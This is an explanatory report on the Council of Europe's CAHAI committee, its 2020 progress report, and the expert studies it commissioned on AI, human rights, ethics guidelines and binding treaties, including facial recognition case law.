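# The Council of Europe's CAHAI background studies and 2020 progress report

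## What was CAHAI, and what did its 2020 progress report say?

The Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence, or CAHAI, was a temporary committee of government representatives at the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation in Strasbourg. Its mandate, which ran from September 2019 to December 2021, was to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain. During 2020 CAHAI received expert studies on AI's effects on human rights, on ethics guidelines and on existing treaties, and it sent a progress report to the ministers who had set it up. Its secretariat published these papers together in December 2020 as *Towards Regulation of AI Systems* (the compilation). They were part of the early work that led to a Council of Europe treaty on AI in 2024.

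### The Council of Europe and its committee

The Council of Europe is separate from the European Union. In 2020 it had 47 member states, including Russia and Turkey; today it has 46, without Russia. Its main decision-making body is the Committee of Ministers. According to the Council of Europe's annual report for 2020, the committee consists of the member states' foreign ministers or their permanent diplomatic representatives in Strasbourg. When the representatives meet in the ministers' place, they are called the Ministers' Deputies.

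The organisation's best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR) of 1950. According to the Council of Europe's *Implementing ECHR judgments*, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights bind the states concerned, and the Committee of Ministers oversees how those states carry them out. The ECHR is therefore a binding instrument, meaning it creates legal obligations for the states that join it. Much of the organisation's other output is soft law, meaning recommendations, guidelines and declarations that are intended to guide conduct but that courts cannot enforce.

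The two kinds of text also differ in reach. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2020), Jörg Polakiewicz, the organisation's director of legal advice, told CAHAI in July 2020 that a recommendation addresses only member states, while a convention is also open to other countries. This mattered in practice for CAHAI because the United States, Japan and Canada had the right to attend its meetings.

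The Council of Europe's Ministers' Deputies approved CAHAI's terms of reference on 11 September 2019. The ministers had asked for the work at their session in Helsinki earlier that year (Council of Europe, *Meeting of the Ministers' Deputies on 11 September 2019*, 2019). The Council of Europe's human rights steering committee (2020) later reprinted the terms in an overview of the organisation's AI work. CAHAI was to complete a feasibility study and produce "potential elements" of a legal framework for AI, based on the organisation's standards and broad consultation. Member states were to send high-ranking experts in digital governance and the law of AI, and each state had one vote. The EU, five observer states (Canada, the Holy See, Japan, Mexico and the United States) and bodies such as the OECD and UNESCO could attend without voting. So could internet companies in partnership with the Council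 of Europe, and civil society groups if CAHAI admitted them.

CAHAI was a small operation. For 2020, its terms of reference allotted €80,000 to two plenary meetings, €19,000 to the Bureau and €14,600 to working groups, and provided for one and a half staff posts in the secretariat. The Bureau, which prepared the committee's work between plenaries, had seven members. Gregor Strojin of Slovenia chaired it and Peggy Valcke of Belgium was vice-chair. The other five members came from Estonia, France, Germany, Italy and Switzerland.

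### Why CAHAI commissioned expert studies

CAHAI first met on 18–20 November 2019. One agenda item was the question "From soft law and ethical principles to a binding legal framework?" According to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Meeting Report* (2019), the delegates left this open, noting that the choice of a suitable legal framework needed more thought. They told the Bureau to have three things mapped first: the rules that already applied to AI, the soft law on AI, and AI's risks and opportunities, including its effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. CAHAI would then use the findings to decide whether it needed a definition of AI and what legal form to recommend.

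The secretariat hired three consultants for the mapping. Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor at the Politecnico di Torino, took the existing international instruments. Marcello Ienca, a researcher at ETH Zurich, took the ethics guidelines, and Catelijne Muller, president of the Dutch organisation ALLAI, took the impact of AI on rights, democracy and the rule of law. Ienca's colleague Effy Vayena joined as co-author, so that four people wrote the three reports. (The progress report speaks of "three independent experts".)

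The Council of Europe's *Abridged report* (2020) shows that the Bureau discussed the consultants' outlines in January 2020 and steered them to some extent. It supported Muller's plan to tie AI's effects to specific articles of the ECHR, but wanted more on democratic systems and some practical measures for developers. It asked Mantelero to cover both binding and non-binding texts from intergovernmental organisations and to concentrate on the Council of Europe's own fields. Autonomous weapons were outside the scope because the organisation's statute excludes national defence. All four authors presented their findings at the second plenary in July 2020. CAHAI "took note" of the reports without adopting their recommendations, and passed them to a working group as material for the feasibility study.

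### The argument of the progress report

The progress report, which the Council of Europe reprinted as the preliminary chapter of the compilation, has 36 numbered paragraphs and three annexes. Much of it covers administrative matters. Paragraph 16 makes a short case for new law. CAHAI wrote that existing legal regimes predate AI applications, which limits how well they can deal with current problems, and that AI significantly affects standards the Council of Europe has already set, in particular the rights in the ECHR. CAHAI called this analysis preliminary. It did not name any law that had fallen short or any right that a particular system had harmed, leaving the evidence to the expert studies.

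CAHAI therefore saw reason to think further about a horizontal framework, meaning one set of rules for AI across all fields (paragraphs 3 and 17). The Council of Europe already had "vertical" texts for single sectors, such as an ethical charter on AI in judicial systems and guidelines on AI and data protection. These would continue, with the horizontal framework as their common base. The framework could rest on impact assessment, a prior examination of how a system might affect human rights. It could consolidate existing standards, for example those in the ECHR or in Convention 108+, the organisation's modernised data protection treaty, or it could develop additional ones. CAHAI expressed no preference between these options, although consolidation could largely restate what states already owe, while additional standards could give them new duties.

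Paragraph 19 turns to the means of making a framework effective, and here the range is very wide. CAHAI wanted the feasibility study to look at:

- verification or certification of AI applications before use, and control by independent authorities;
- "sandboxing", in which regulators let people test a new technology in a closed or limited setting and try out new rules on it at the same time;
- regulation of the people who build AI, for instance through a professional order for data scientists, a "Hippocratic Oath" for AI professionals or a "Driver's License" for AI.

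A certification scheme can keep a product off the market, while an oath depends mostly on the person who swears it. CAHAI did not rank the ideas or discuss their costs. The report's closing requests mention only the training and organisation of certain professions, and do not refer to the oath or the licence by name.

### The pandemic as subject and obstacle

CAHAI discussed COVID-19 in four paragraphs (22–25). It first described how AI was helping with vaccine research, diagnostics, modelling the pandemic's course and sorting through thousands of new research papers. It then raised concerns about other uses. Authorities had used facial recognition, location tracking and drones to check whether people obeyed containment measures, and developers had built apps that warned users of contact with possible carriers of the virus. CAHAI wrote that such uses significantly affect privacy and freedom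 of movement. It warned that without adequate safeguards they could lead to the "trivialisation" of mass surveillance, evidently meaning that people would come to see it as normal.

The warning is plausible, but CAHAI named no country and cited no case. Paragraph 24 is less directly about AI. It deals with children who lost schooling during lockdowns because they had no laptops, and with families who favour boys' education over girls' when money is short. The link to AI is that fewer women might later enter the field. CAHAI concluded from all this that a legal framework had become more relevant, and that it "might wish to consider" whether the framework should provide for the use of AI in special situations such as a pandemic.

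The pandemic also disrupted the committee itself. CAHAI had planned its second plenary for 11–13 March 2020 in Strasbourg but had to postpone it to July, when it met by videoconference. Some of the money for the March meeting was lost. In between, the Bureau met online and the secretariat consulted members in writing. CAHAI agreed to set up working groups during these written consultations.

### Money, and two requests to the ministers

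According to paragraphs 32 and 33, the budget covered plenary and Bureau meetings and part of the cost of a few working group meetings. It left nothing for wider consultations, further experts or publicity, so CAHAI invited member and observer states to make voluntary contributions. An outside commentary, *CoE CAHAI Unveiled its Roadmap Until the End of 2021* (2020), said this could hinder a complete and effective framework. Japan made a contribution, which as of November was to pay for a publication on CAHAI's work and a video. The regular budget seems not to have changed, since the revised terms of reference in the Council of Europe's *Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)* (2019) give the same amounts for 2020 and 2021 as the original ones.

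In paragraph 35, CAHAI asked the Committee of Ministers to instruct it to make substantive progress on the feasibility study by November 2020, so that in January 2021 it could start work on the elements of a legal framework and consult widely on them. The framework "could regulate" AI with a significant impact on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which suggests that CAHAI did not intend it to cover every AI system. CAHAI also asked to be instructed to propose measures for putting the framework into practice, such as impact assessments and the certification of algorithms.

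Much of this was already in CAHAI's mandate. Under its 2019 terms of reference, CAHAI had to complete a feasibility study and produce potential elements of a framework. The request mainly added a timetable and the practical measures.

The progress report uses tentative wording nearly everywhere it discusses law. The framework "could" consolidate standards, rest on impact assessment and provide a basis for other initiatives. CAHAI was much more confident about the Council of Europe's own role, which it called "crucial", and its initiative, which it called "unique". The firmest language on law is in paragraphs 4 and 18, where CAHAI saw an opportunity to support the work of other international organisations by "enacting a concrete instrument based on human rights", but it did not say that the instrument should be binding. CAHAI requested further work in the report and did not decide in favour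 of a treaty.

### The plan for the feasibility study

Annex I, a draft table of contents for the feasibility study, shows how open the question of legal form still was. The draft has ten chapters. They run from the scope of a framework through "green" and "red" areas (positive and problematic uses of AI) and the mapping of existing instruments to the main elements of a framework, with liability for damage among them. Chapter 8 was to compare five options for the legal form:

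1. updating existing binding instruments;
2. a convention;
3. a framework convention, a treaty that typically sets out general principles and leaves much of the detail to states or to later agreements;
4. one or more soft law instruments;
5. other support for member states, such as the identification of best practices.

Another heading in the same chapter covers combinations, in which a treaty-type text would contain the horizontal rules and separate instruments of other kinds would cover individual sectors. For each option, the study was to describe the content, the addressees, the added value, the role of private actors and what member states expected.

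Annex II is a roadmap, and Annex III divides the work among three groups. Each was to have up to 20 experts from member states, plus interested participants and observers. The Policy Development Group had the largest job. It was to contribute to the feasibility study, identify high-risk and high-opportunity uses of AI and prepare proposals for "a specific legal instrument". The Consultations and Outreach Group was to work out whom to consult and how. The Legal Frameworks Group would start only in January 2021, when it would turn the findings into possible provisions and, "as appropriate", draft legal texts. One observer, the Greek digital rights organisation Homo Digitalis, helped draft three chapters of the feasibility study, including the one on legal options.

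### Russia and the size of the Bureau

Attendance at Bureau meetings was disputed from the start. On 19 November 2019, during the first plenary, the Russian delegation sent a letter asking for a "special status" in Bureau meetings and offering to head a working group, according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged report* (2019) on the Bureau's first meeting. CAHAI responded by letting several states, including Russia, Armenia, Azerbaijan, the Netherlands and Spain, attend the January 2020 meeting without a vote and at their own expense. Some member states then raised concerns about this arrangement in the Rapporteur Group on Legal Co-operation, which examines legal matters for the Committee of Ministers.

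In July 2020 Russia went further and proposed adding six members to the Bureau, for a total of 13. The Council of Europe would not pay the new members' expenses. Russia's representative argued that a larger Bureau would be more representative and would let all interested countries play a more active part. Germany, Spain, Armenia and Azerbaijan spoke in favour. Andorra objected that only some Bureau members would have to bear their own costs, and the Czech Republic preferred to keep the Bureau as it was and have states contribute through the working groups. Strojin pointed out that only the Committee of Ministers could change the Bureau's size. Russia then asked that other states at least be able to attend the next Bureau meeting, but the Czech Republic's objection blocked the request because the rules required consensus.

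The ministers decided on nine members in September. The two new seats went to Romania and the United Kingdom, according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Meeting Report* (2020) on the Bureau's November session. Russia did get a leading role elsewhere when Andrey Neznamov, who directed AI regulation at the Russian bank Sberbank, became co-chair of the Consultations and Outreach Group.

### How the ministers received the report

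The progress report was due on 31 May 2020. CAHAI approved a text by written procedure, and on 7 July Strojin presented it to the Rapporteur Group on Legal Co-operation while Valcke chaired the plenary. The Rapporteur Group postponed its examination to 15 September. CAHAI used the delay to update the report with the decisions of the July plenary, but paragraph 29 still lists the third plenary for 30 November to 2 December, although CAHAI had by then moved it to 15–17 December. The Ministers' Deputies dealt with the report on 23 September, almost four months after the deadline. CAHAI did not wait for their answer before working on the feasibility study, and its Policy Development Group held its first meeting on 21 and 22 September.

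Official accounts differ on how the Committee of Ministers responded to the report. CAHAI's own web page, the Council of Europe's *Publication of the first progress report of the Ad hoc Committee* (2020), says the Committee "approved" the report and calls it a clear roadmap "towards a Council of Europe legal instrument". Claudia Luciani, a senior official of the organisation, spoke in November of its "adoption" by the ministers. The ministers' own notice, the Council of Europe's *Meeting of the Ministers’ Deputies on 23 September 2020* (2020), uses weaker wording, saying that the Deputies "took note" of the report and instructed CAHAI to make progress on its conclusions, including the feasibility study. The Council of Europe's annual report agrees with the notice and adds that CAHAI was to consider synergy with the work of other international organisations.

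The ministers' version describes what they did more accurately. Taking note of a document means acknowledging it without adopting its contents, whereas approving it would normally imply agreement. Had the ministers approved the report, CAHAI could have presented the horizontal framework and the reliance on impact assessment as their policy. Instead, CAHAI was told to carry on, and no government had committed to a treaty or even to the view that existing law was inadequate. Officials understood that the main decision was still to come. Jan Kleijssen, the director responsible for the organisation's information society work, told the Bureau in November that for 2022 the Committee of Ministers could agree that a legal instrument was feasible and give CAHAI the mandate to establish one.

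## How did Catelijne Muller's study describe AI's effects on rights, and what did it propose?

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Rights*, Catelijne Muller (2020) identified the rights that AI affects or is likely to affect and proposed what states could do about it. She wrote the 20-page study, CAHAI(2020)06-fin, as a consultant to CAHAI, and it is dated 24 June 2020. According to its cover, its opinions are not necessarily those of CAHAI or the Council of Europe. Muller also headed ALLAI, was rapporteur on AI for the European Economic and Social Committee, and was a member of the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which wrote ethics guidelines for the European Commission in 2019.

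Paragraph numbers are the safest way to locate passages in the study, because Muller's introduction gives the wrong chapter numbers. It places AI's effects in Chapter II and her proposals in Chapters III and IV, but the effects are in Chapter III and the proposals in Chapters IV and V. But the paragraph numbers differ in the December 2020 compilation, where the list of red lines moved from paragraph 75 to 72.

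Muller goes through articles of the ECHR and the European Social Charter, the Council of Europe's treaty on social and economic rights, and explains how particular uses of AI could interfere with each. She relied on books, academic articles and a few press reports, and collected no new data. Her legal argument from examples can show that a right is at risk, but not how often AI harms it. Muller also wanted lawmakers to consider the people and organisations around the software as well as the software itself (paragraph 9), and to cover both the development and the use of a system (paragraph 11).

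### Six areas of impact

Muller groups the rights to liberty, a fair trial, no punishment without law and private life (Articles 5 to 8 ECHR) under human dignity. One of her concerns is predictive policing software, which looks for correlations and so can single out people because they share an address, an income level, debts or a type of relative with earlier cases (15). Muller argues that this is not actual suspicion that a particular person has committed a crime, and that the characteristics and their weights are often unknown. Her argument is convincing where police arrest someone because of a score but weaker where they use predictions only to decide where to patrol, and she does not separate the two.

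Freedom of the individual covers expression and assembly (Articles 10 and 11). Muller's main concern is a "chilling" effect, in which people stop doing something lawful because they expect someone to watch or judge them. For instance, if lenders and employers score people on all their data, some people might avoid certain newspapers or keep their opinions to themselves (29).

On equality, Muller starts with Amazon's recruitment software, which favoured men because the company had trained it on the profiles of successful employees, who were men (37). But she denies that bad data is the only cause of bias. The designers of a fraud detection system have to decide whether to catch as many fraudsters as possible or to avoid flagging innocent people (39), and they would face that choice even with better data. She calls the idea of removing all bias from AI "wishful thinking", citing a paper she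 co-wrote. Her point about design choices holds without that citation, and it means that a law on data quality alone would miss part of the problem.

The section on social and economic rights is mostly about work. Muller accepts that AI can take over dangerous or boring tasks, but warns that constant monitoring could make workers hesitate to use their right to organise under Article 5 of the Social Charter (40). She also expects people to lose skills as AI takes over their decisions, leaving few who could step in when a system fails (41).

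Muller raises that worry again under democracy, where she describes a systemic risk in centralised decisions (49–50). One person's error has limited effects when many people decide separately, but if a few AI systems replace them, a single failure could be catastrophic. She points to sudden crashes on financial markets, where trading programs interact faster than people can follow. Hospitals, transport and energy networks could become vulnerable in a similar way. This risk has more to do with the resilience of infrastructure than with democracy, and she does not tie it to any article of the ECHR. Including it is still useful, because a review of one right at a time would probably miss it. She is more cautious about elections, acknowledging that nobody knows exactly how much micro-targeted advertising influences voters (47).

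Muller's best example of AI's effect on the rule of law is online speech. Courts used to determine what counted as illegal hate speech, whereas now mostly private AI systems determine whether a post stays up (55). She says AI could also strengthen the rule of law, for example by helping agencies detect corruption (58).

### Proposals within existing law

Muller divides her proposals according to whether existing law is adequate. In paragraphs 60 to 72, she assumes that it is, or that states can make it so with better enforcement. She first proposes a framework convention that "translates" the rights in the ECHR to AI, because many developers and users seem unaware that their systems affect human rights (60).

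Because people cannot complain about a system they do not know about, Muller next proposes an obligation to disclose AI that can affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law, including a register of each application's risk class and transparency requirements (61). Developers and users would then carry out an impact assessment, possibly under a legal duty, and would have to account for the results and the design decisions they based on them (62–63).

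Private companies are a harder problem because human rights treaties bind states. Muller suggests a structure that would legally oblige companies to comply with human rights and to provide access to justice when they fail to do so (65). She asks whether states should accept the power of large AI companies and make sure the companies use it responsibly, or challenge that power. She does not answer, but a legal duty on companies is compatible with either course.

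For public services and vital infrastructure she recommends distributed decision-making with human oversight, of which she distinguishes three kinds (68–69):

- human-in-the-loop, where a person can intervene in every decision, which she considers often impossible or undesirable;
- human-on-the-loop, where people can intervene during design and monitor the system in operation;
- human-in-command, where people oversee the system's wider effects and can decide not to use it at all.

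Finally, states could write fairness, accountability and transparency into their binding procurement rules (72). This seems one of her more practical ideas, because governments would buy only systems compatible with the rule of law and companies would have a commercial reason to build them. She also says governments must halt AI applications that "increase inequality" (70), but gives no test for identifying them.

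### Question Zero, red lines and new rights

The remaining proposals are for situations in which existing rights protect people too little or too late. Muller writes that society may then need to pause and answer "question zero", which is whether to allow a particular AI system or use at all, and if so under what conditions (73). This makes refusal an option, whereas people carrying out an impact assessment can easily assume that the system will go ahead in some form. Her other proposals for these situations include new or adapted rights, a special democratic oversight mechanism, and a duty on the owners of powerful systems to take account of the people they affect. Muller wants a precautionary approach for unacceptable risks and threats of substantial harm, and suggests a risk-based one for other applications (74). She does not say who should answer question zero or by what procedure.

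She lists six candidates for red lines (75):

1. indiscriminate facial and other biometric recognition, by states or companies;
2. mass surveillance with AI, including through location data and online behaviour;
3. tracking, profiling, scoring or nudging people through biometric and behaviour recognition;
4. social scoring;
5. covert AI systems and deep fakes;
6. "human-AI interfaces".

Several of these had already come up in the EU expert group. According to Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger and Urs Bergmann of the retailer Zalando had the task of defining what nobody in Europe should do with AI. Their list included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI that operates in disguise. Industry representatives, who made up half of the 52 members if lobby associations are counted, successfully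 pushed to remove the term "red lines". In March 2019 Metzinger (2019) complained in slides for a European Parliament event that no non-negotiable red lines remained. Muller's study includes all of the listed examples except weapons research, which was outside CAHAI's remit.

Muller's red lines could be bans, moratoria or strong conditions on use, so a government could respect one and still use the technology. The sixth item is unusable as written because "human-AI interfaces", taken literally, would include every chatbot and voice assistant. She may have meant devices that connect the brain to a computer, but she didn't explain the item in the study or when she repeated it in ALLAI's *It's Human Rights Day*, her December 2020 summary.

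Alongside the red lines, Muller proposes five new or adapted rights (77). People would have a right to human autonomy, agency and oversight over AI, a right to an explanation of AI outcomes, and a separate right to physical, psychological and moral integrity. States would also strengthen the right to privacy against mass surveillance and extend data privacy to indiscriminate online tracking, even when it relies on non-personal data. The right to an explanation most clearly adds to existing protections. Muller says the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, grants this right only where a system processes personal data, and she would remove that limit. The case for a separate right to integrity is less clear, because she says Article 8 already protects integrity (17).

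### Facial recognition in a public square

Muller discusses facial recognition through most of the study. Police cameras might, for example, scan everyone who crosses a public square and compare their faces with a watchlist. Under Article 8, Muller argues that capturing a face even briefly affects private life, and that the system intrudes on people's psychological integrity even if it deletes the image at once, because they know they are being watched and may change their behaviour (18). Under Article 10, people lose "group anonymity", the ordinary expectation that nobody will identify each person in a crowd (28). Under Article 11, they may stay away from demonstrations. Her example is Hong Kong, where protesters wore masks and used lasers against the cameras (35). This shows that protesters feared identification, but not that the cameras kept people at home, since these protesters came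 anyway.

Now suppose the camera estimates people's mood or sorts them into categories without trying to identify them. Muller sees a gap in the GDPR here, because it defines biometric data as data that "allow or confirm" someone's unique identification, and a system with another aim might fall outside that definition (23–24). The gap is probably real but narrower than she implies. A clear image of a face may well "allow" identification whatever the operator intends. The purpose matters more in Article 9, which restricts the use of biometric data for uniquely identifying a person. An operator who only categorises people could escape that stricter rule, but the ordinary rules on personal data would still apply. The GDPR also does not cover police work against crime, which has a separate EU directive, so in the square this point mainly concerns shops and advertisers.

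If the cameras violate someone's rights, Muller wants the authorities to stop the unlawful use, guarantee that it will not happen again and repair the damage to the individual or the community (67). She adds that remedies may not be enough for some applications, which is why she proposes the red line on "indiscriminate" recognition. She does not define "indiscriminate", so a police force could argue that the word does not cover cameras that scan everyone but search only for people on a list.

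Even for AI uses that a red line prohibits, she would allow exceptions "such as for national security purposes" if the use is evidence-based, necessary and proportionate, takes place in a controlled environment and, where applicable, lasts for a limited time (76). This could permit much of what the red line prohibits. Governments commonly justify surveillance on security grounds, and Article 8 already permits interference on those grounds when it is lawful and necessary. The main conditions she adds to Article 8's are the controlled environment and the time limit. Read strictly, they would rule out permanent cameras in an open square, but a government could easily read them more loosely.

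### The court cases behind footnote 39

Muller thought it might be too soon to judge whether people had enough access to justice in cases involving AI (64). In footnote 39 she cited three recent national judgments on AI and Article 8. The Dutch judgment stands. She misdescribed the French one, and judges overturned the British one seven weeks after the date of her study.

The Dutch case concerned SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare and tax fraud. The Hague District Court announced in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* that the legislation violated Article 8. According to ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor Mensenrechten et al. v. Netherlands* (2020), a case summary by a human rights network, the court found the safeguards insufficient and the system neither transparent nor verifiable. The government had kept its risk models secret. It announced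 on 23 April 2020 that it would not appeal.

Muller wrote that a French court had found facial recognition in schools to violate Article 8 ECHR. The claimants in *La Quadrature du Net et autres* (2020) had invoked that article, but the Tribunal administratif de Marseille saw no need to examine it. The court annulled a regional council's decision to test facial recognition gates at two high schools because the council had no power over the supervision of pupils and because the plan breached Article 9 of the GDPR. It found that a signed form was not enough to show free consent, since pupils are under the school's authority, and that the council had not shown that badges would be inadequate.

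The British case comes closest to the use of facial recognition in a public square. South Wales Police had used live facial recognition in about 50 deployments and may have scanned some 500,000 faces. Muller cited the 2019 ruling in which Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, lost his challenge. On 11 August 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) that the use was not "in accordance with the law" under Article 8, because there was no clear guidance on where police could use the cameras and whom they could put on a watchlist. The court also found the data protection impact assessment deficient and faulted the police for not checking whether the software was biased by race or sex, although it saw no clear evidence that it was. The police did not appeal further. CAHAI's secretariat nevertheless reprinted Muller's footnote unchanged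 four months later in the compilation by Ben-Israel, Cerdio and colleagues (2020), *Towards Regulation of AI Systems*.

The appeal supports Muller only in part. Bridges won under existing law, which suggests that the ECHR could do more than she assumes in calling for red lines. But the Court of Appeal also held that the use was proportionate, because its potential benefits were great and its impact on Bridges was minor. Muller's view that AI's impact must also be assessed for society as a whole (74) is a reasonable objection to weighing public benefits against the effect on one man, because a slight intrusion on each of 500,000 people might add up to a serious one.

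A later London case concerned the same three articles as Muller's example. Shaun Thompson, whom police had stopped after facial recognition matched him to a picture of his brother, and Silkie Carlo of the campaign group Big Brother Watch challenged the Metropolitan Police's policy on the technology. The High Court ruled against them in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026). The judges accepted that facial recognition may engage Articles 10 and 11, particularly at protests, but found the policy lawful because it limits deployments to three defined situations and requires officers to consider chilling effects each time. Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*, on the day of the ruling, that an appeal would follow.

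Neither side put Question Zero to the court. The claimants did not argue that the technology was unlawful in principle or that the policy was disproportionate, and Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, considers that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. The judges said the merits of facial recognition were not their concern. The police are expanding its use and planned to put cameras on street infrastructure in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). In a six-month pilot in Croydon, more than 470,000 people passed such cameras and police made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 people. Big Brother Watch wants the police to stop until Parliament legislates, which is close to the pause for reflection that Muller had in mind.

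### What has dated

Muller described the AI of 2020 as "narrow", meaning that each system could perform only very specific tasks. She also described it as lacking common sense, since it might label a cat correctly without any conception of what a cat is (8). This description no longer fits the leading systems of late 2026. A single general-purpose model can write software, carry out long tasks as an agent and prove mathematical theorems that specialists had failed to prove for decades, although such models still make mistakes on questions that people find easy. Her legal arguments mostly still hold, because a more capable system can still treat people as suspects based on a profile, and its designers still have to choose what it should aim for.

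The study's treatment of more advanced AI has aged worse. Muller gave it one paragraph (79) and wrote that some people regard artificial general intelligence, artificial consciousness and superintelligence as long-term concerns, while many others consider them unrealistic. The wording closely follows a footnote in the EU guidelines. According to Klöver and Fanta, that footnote was all that remained of a section on long-term risks after two members of the expert group threatened to withdraw over that section. Muller recommended close monitoring and a "risk-based" approach. Six months later, the approach in ALLAI's summary was "precautionary", which is stricter by her own distinction in paragraph 74, and she did not explain the change.

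### CAHAI's discussion in July 2020

Muller presented the study at the July plenary during an agenda item on "green" and "red" areas of AI. According to the Council of Europe's *2nd Plenary Meeting* (2020), she asked members to start from Question Zero and described red zones, where AI would be severely restricted, and green zones, where it could develop. Her study does not include green zones, and she seems to have taken them from the agenda.

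Members answered that they should consider opportunities as well as risks before deciding on an application, and that delegating certain court tasks to AI would be risky. Russia's representative called for common international technical standards and wanted the developers who benefit most from AI to be responsible for its proper functioning. Muller replied that the protection of fundamental rights was robust but "not completely fit for its purpose", a firmer statement than in her study, where she wrote only that existing law might fail in some situations. Later in the meeting, the representative of Access Now, a digital rights organisation, also asked CAHAI to pay attention to red lines.

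CAHAI only took note of the study, as it did with the other two (25). The Council of Europe's meeting report records no discussion of individual red lines or new rights.

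## What did the compilation "Towards Regulation of AI Systems" find in existing rules and guidelines?

The compilation contains the reprinted progress report and six papers by ten authors. Japan funded it through a voluntary contribution, and it went online alongside CAHAI's December 2020 plenary, according to the Council of Europe's *The feasibility study on AI legal framework adopted by the CAHAI* (2020). The international chapters come first: Muller's, then Ienca and Vayena's review of ethics guidelines and Mantelero's study of binding treaties. Chapters on Israel, Japan and Mexico follow. The volume, by Ben-Israel and colleagues, carries a notice at the front that the views are the authors' own and not necessarily the Council of Europe's.

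The volume has no joint conclusion. Ienca and Vayena's review and Mantelero's study are the most relevant to whether new law was needed, because a convention would add little if voluntary guidelines or existing treaties already dealt with AI well enough.

### A review of 116 ethics guidelines

In *AI Ethics Guidelines*, Ienca and Vayena (2020) set out to map the soft law on AI. In February 2020 they searched four existing collections of AI policy documents, the websites of 45 leading AI companies and the open web. They accepted documents in English, German, French, Spanish, Dutch, Italian and Greek. They excluded legislation, official standards, academic articles and anything from intergovernmental bodies, such as the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI.

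The search produced 116 documents, almost 94 per cent of them from 2016 or later. Government agencies issued 39, companies and their alliances 36, academic and research bodies 28, and non-governmental organisations 13. Ienca and Vayena coded the texts by hand and sorted the themes into eleven categories from their 2019 review with Anna Jobin. They also ran an automated search for words in each category.

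| Principle | Documents (of 116) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 101 | 87% |
| Justice and fairness | 97 | 84% |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 84 | 72% |
| Responsibility | 79 | 68% |
| Privacy | 74 | 64% |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 58 | 50% |
| Freedom and autonomy | 48 | 41% |
| Trustworthiness | 41 | 35% |
| Sustainability | 20 | 17% |
| Dignity | 20 | 17% |
| Solidarity | 10 | 9% |

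No principle appears in all 116 documents, but the five most common each appear in well over half. The documents differ much more on what to do in practice. Companies tended to reduce transparency to explainability, meaning technical methods that help experts understand a system's output, while data protection authorities stressed audits. On fairness, companies favoured technical standards, and government agencies preferred monitoring, rights of appeal and public oversight. (In their discussion, Ienca and Vayena attribute the preference for technical solutions to public bodies, which contradicts their findings and is probably a mistake.) Some principles also conflict. Developers may need larger and more varied datasets to reduce bias, but privacy requires giving people more control over their data.

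Ienca and Vayena recommend the five leading principles as priority areas for binding rules, and expect the principles' wide acceptance to improve compliance. This seems optimistic, because those who endorse a principle may disagree about what it requires. Under transparency, a company may publish a method for explaining its model, while a regulator may want to inspect the company's data. A law would have to choose between these versions or require both. Ienca and Vayena recognize this difficulty, since they say lawmakers must first clarify the principles and should expect public disagreement about binding solutions. They also warn lawmakers not to copy the gaps in the guidelines, such as the little attention given to sustainability, dignity and solidarity.

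### Human rights and geography in the guidelines

Ienca and Vayena found that only 62 of the 116 documents (53 per cent) explicitly call for promoting human rights or warn against violating them. The share was higher for organisations based in Council of Europe member states (57.9 per cent) than for all others (49.6 per cent).

The review's own figures show that the member states were ahead of the observers, but not that they were ahead of everyone else. In countries with observer status at the Council of Europe, the share works out at 37 per cent, and four-fifths of those documents came from the United States. For documents from neither members nor observers it was 68 per cent, higher than in the member states. This last group has only 25 documents. The countries that Ienca and Vayena list account for 11 of them, and international organisations probably issued most of the others.

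The United States and the United Kingdom produced about 40 per cent of the guidelines, and no document came from an African or South American country. Ienca and Vayena rightly worry that richer countries are shaping the debate. But part of the gap may come from their search, which did not cover Portuguese and so could easily have missed guidelines from Brazil. They admit that their sample may lean towards English.

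### What keyword matching cannot show

The automated search counted a theme as present if a document contained a single matching word. The word lists were broad, with "protection" and "security" counting towards non-maleficence, "choice" towards autonomy and "benefits" towards beneficence. A company document that mentioned "benefits" to customers in one sentence could therefore count the same as a research institute's report with a whole chapter on the common good. Word matching cannot show whether the writers defined a principle, endorsed it or planned to act on it.

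This matters most for the comparison between regions, which relies on the automated search. For instance, Ienca and Vayena report that documents from member states emphasize solidarity more, but their table lists only ten documents on solidarity worldwide. The human rights figure is more reliable because they separated explicit calls to protect rights from passing mentions. Neither method could show whether anyone followed the guidelines.

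In their review, Ienca and Vayena consider soft law useful for influencing public decisions and steering development, but not as a substitute for binding law. They argue that companies' conflict of interest creates a particular risk that people will promote self-regulation to "bypass or obviate mandatory governance". For example, a company could point to its own published principles as proof that it needs no regulator.

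Ienca and Vayena support their warning about conflicts of interest by citing Metzinger's observation that the private sector shapes much of the debate on AI ethics. Their data are consistent with the warning but do not prove it. Companies favoured solutions that they could carry out themselves, but they issued slightly fewer documents than governments, and a count of documents does not show why they were written. The argument is still reasonable, and it does not depend on the 116 documents.

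### Mantelero's method and the February 2020 survey

In *Analysis of the International legally binding instruments*, Mantelero (2020) examined treaties that states had drafted without AI in mind, so he could not simply compare existing AI rules. He first mapped the principles in these treaties and in the non-binding texts that implement them, then adapted those principles to AI, and finally checked how far they could be harmonised across data protection, health, democracy and justice.

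To prepare the mapping, he surveyed the Council of Europe's own departments between 12 and 28 February 2020. He asked open-ended questions about relevant instruments, areas that AI affects, guiding principles and missing issues. Non-discrimination came up 15 times, diversity, inclusion and pluralism 13 times, privacy and data protection 11 times and transparency 9 times. Human control came up 7 times and accountability only 3 times.

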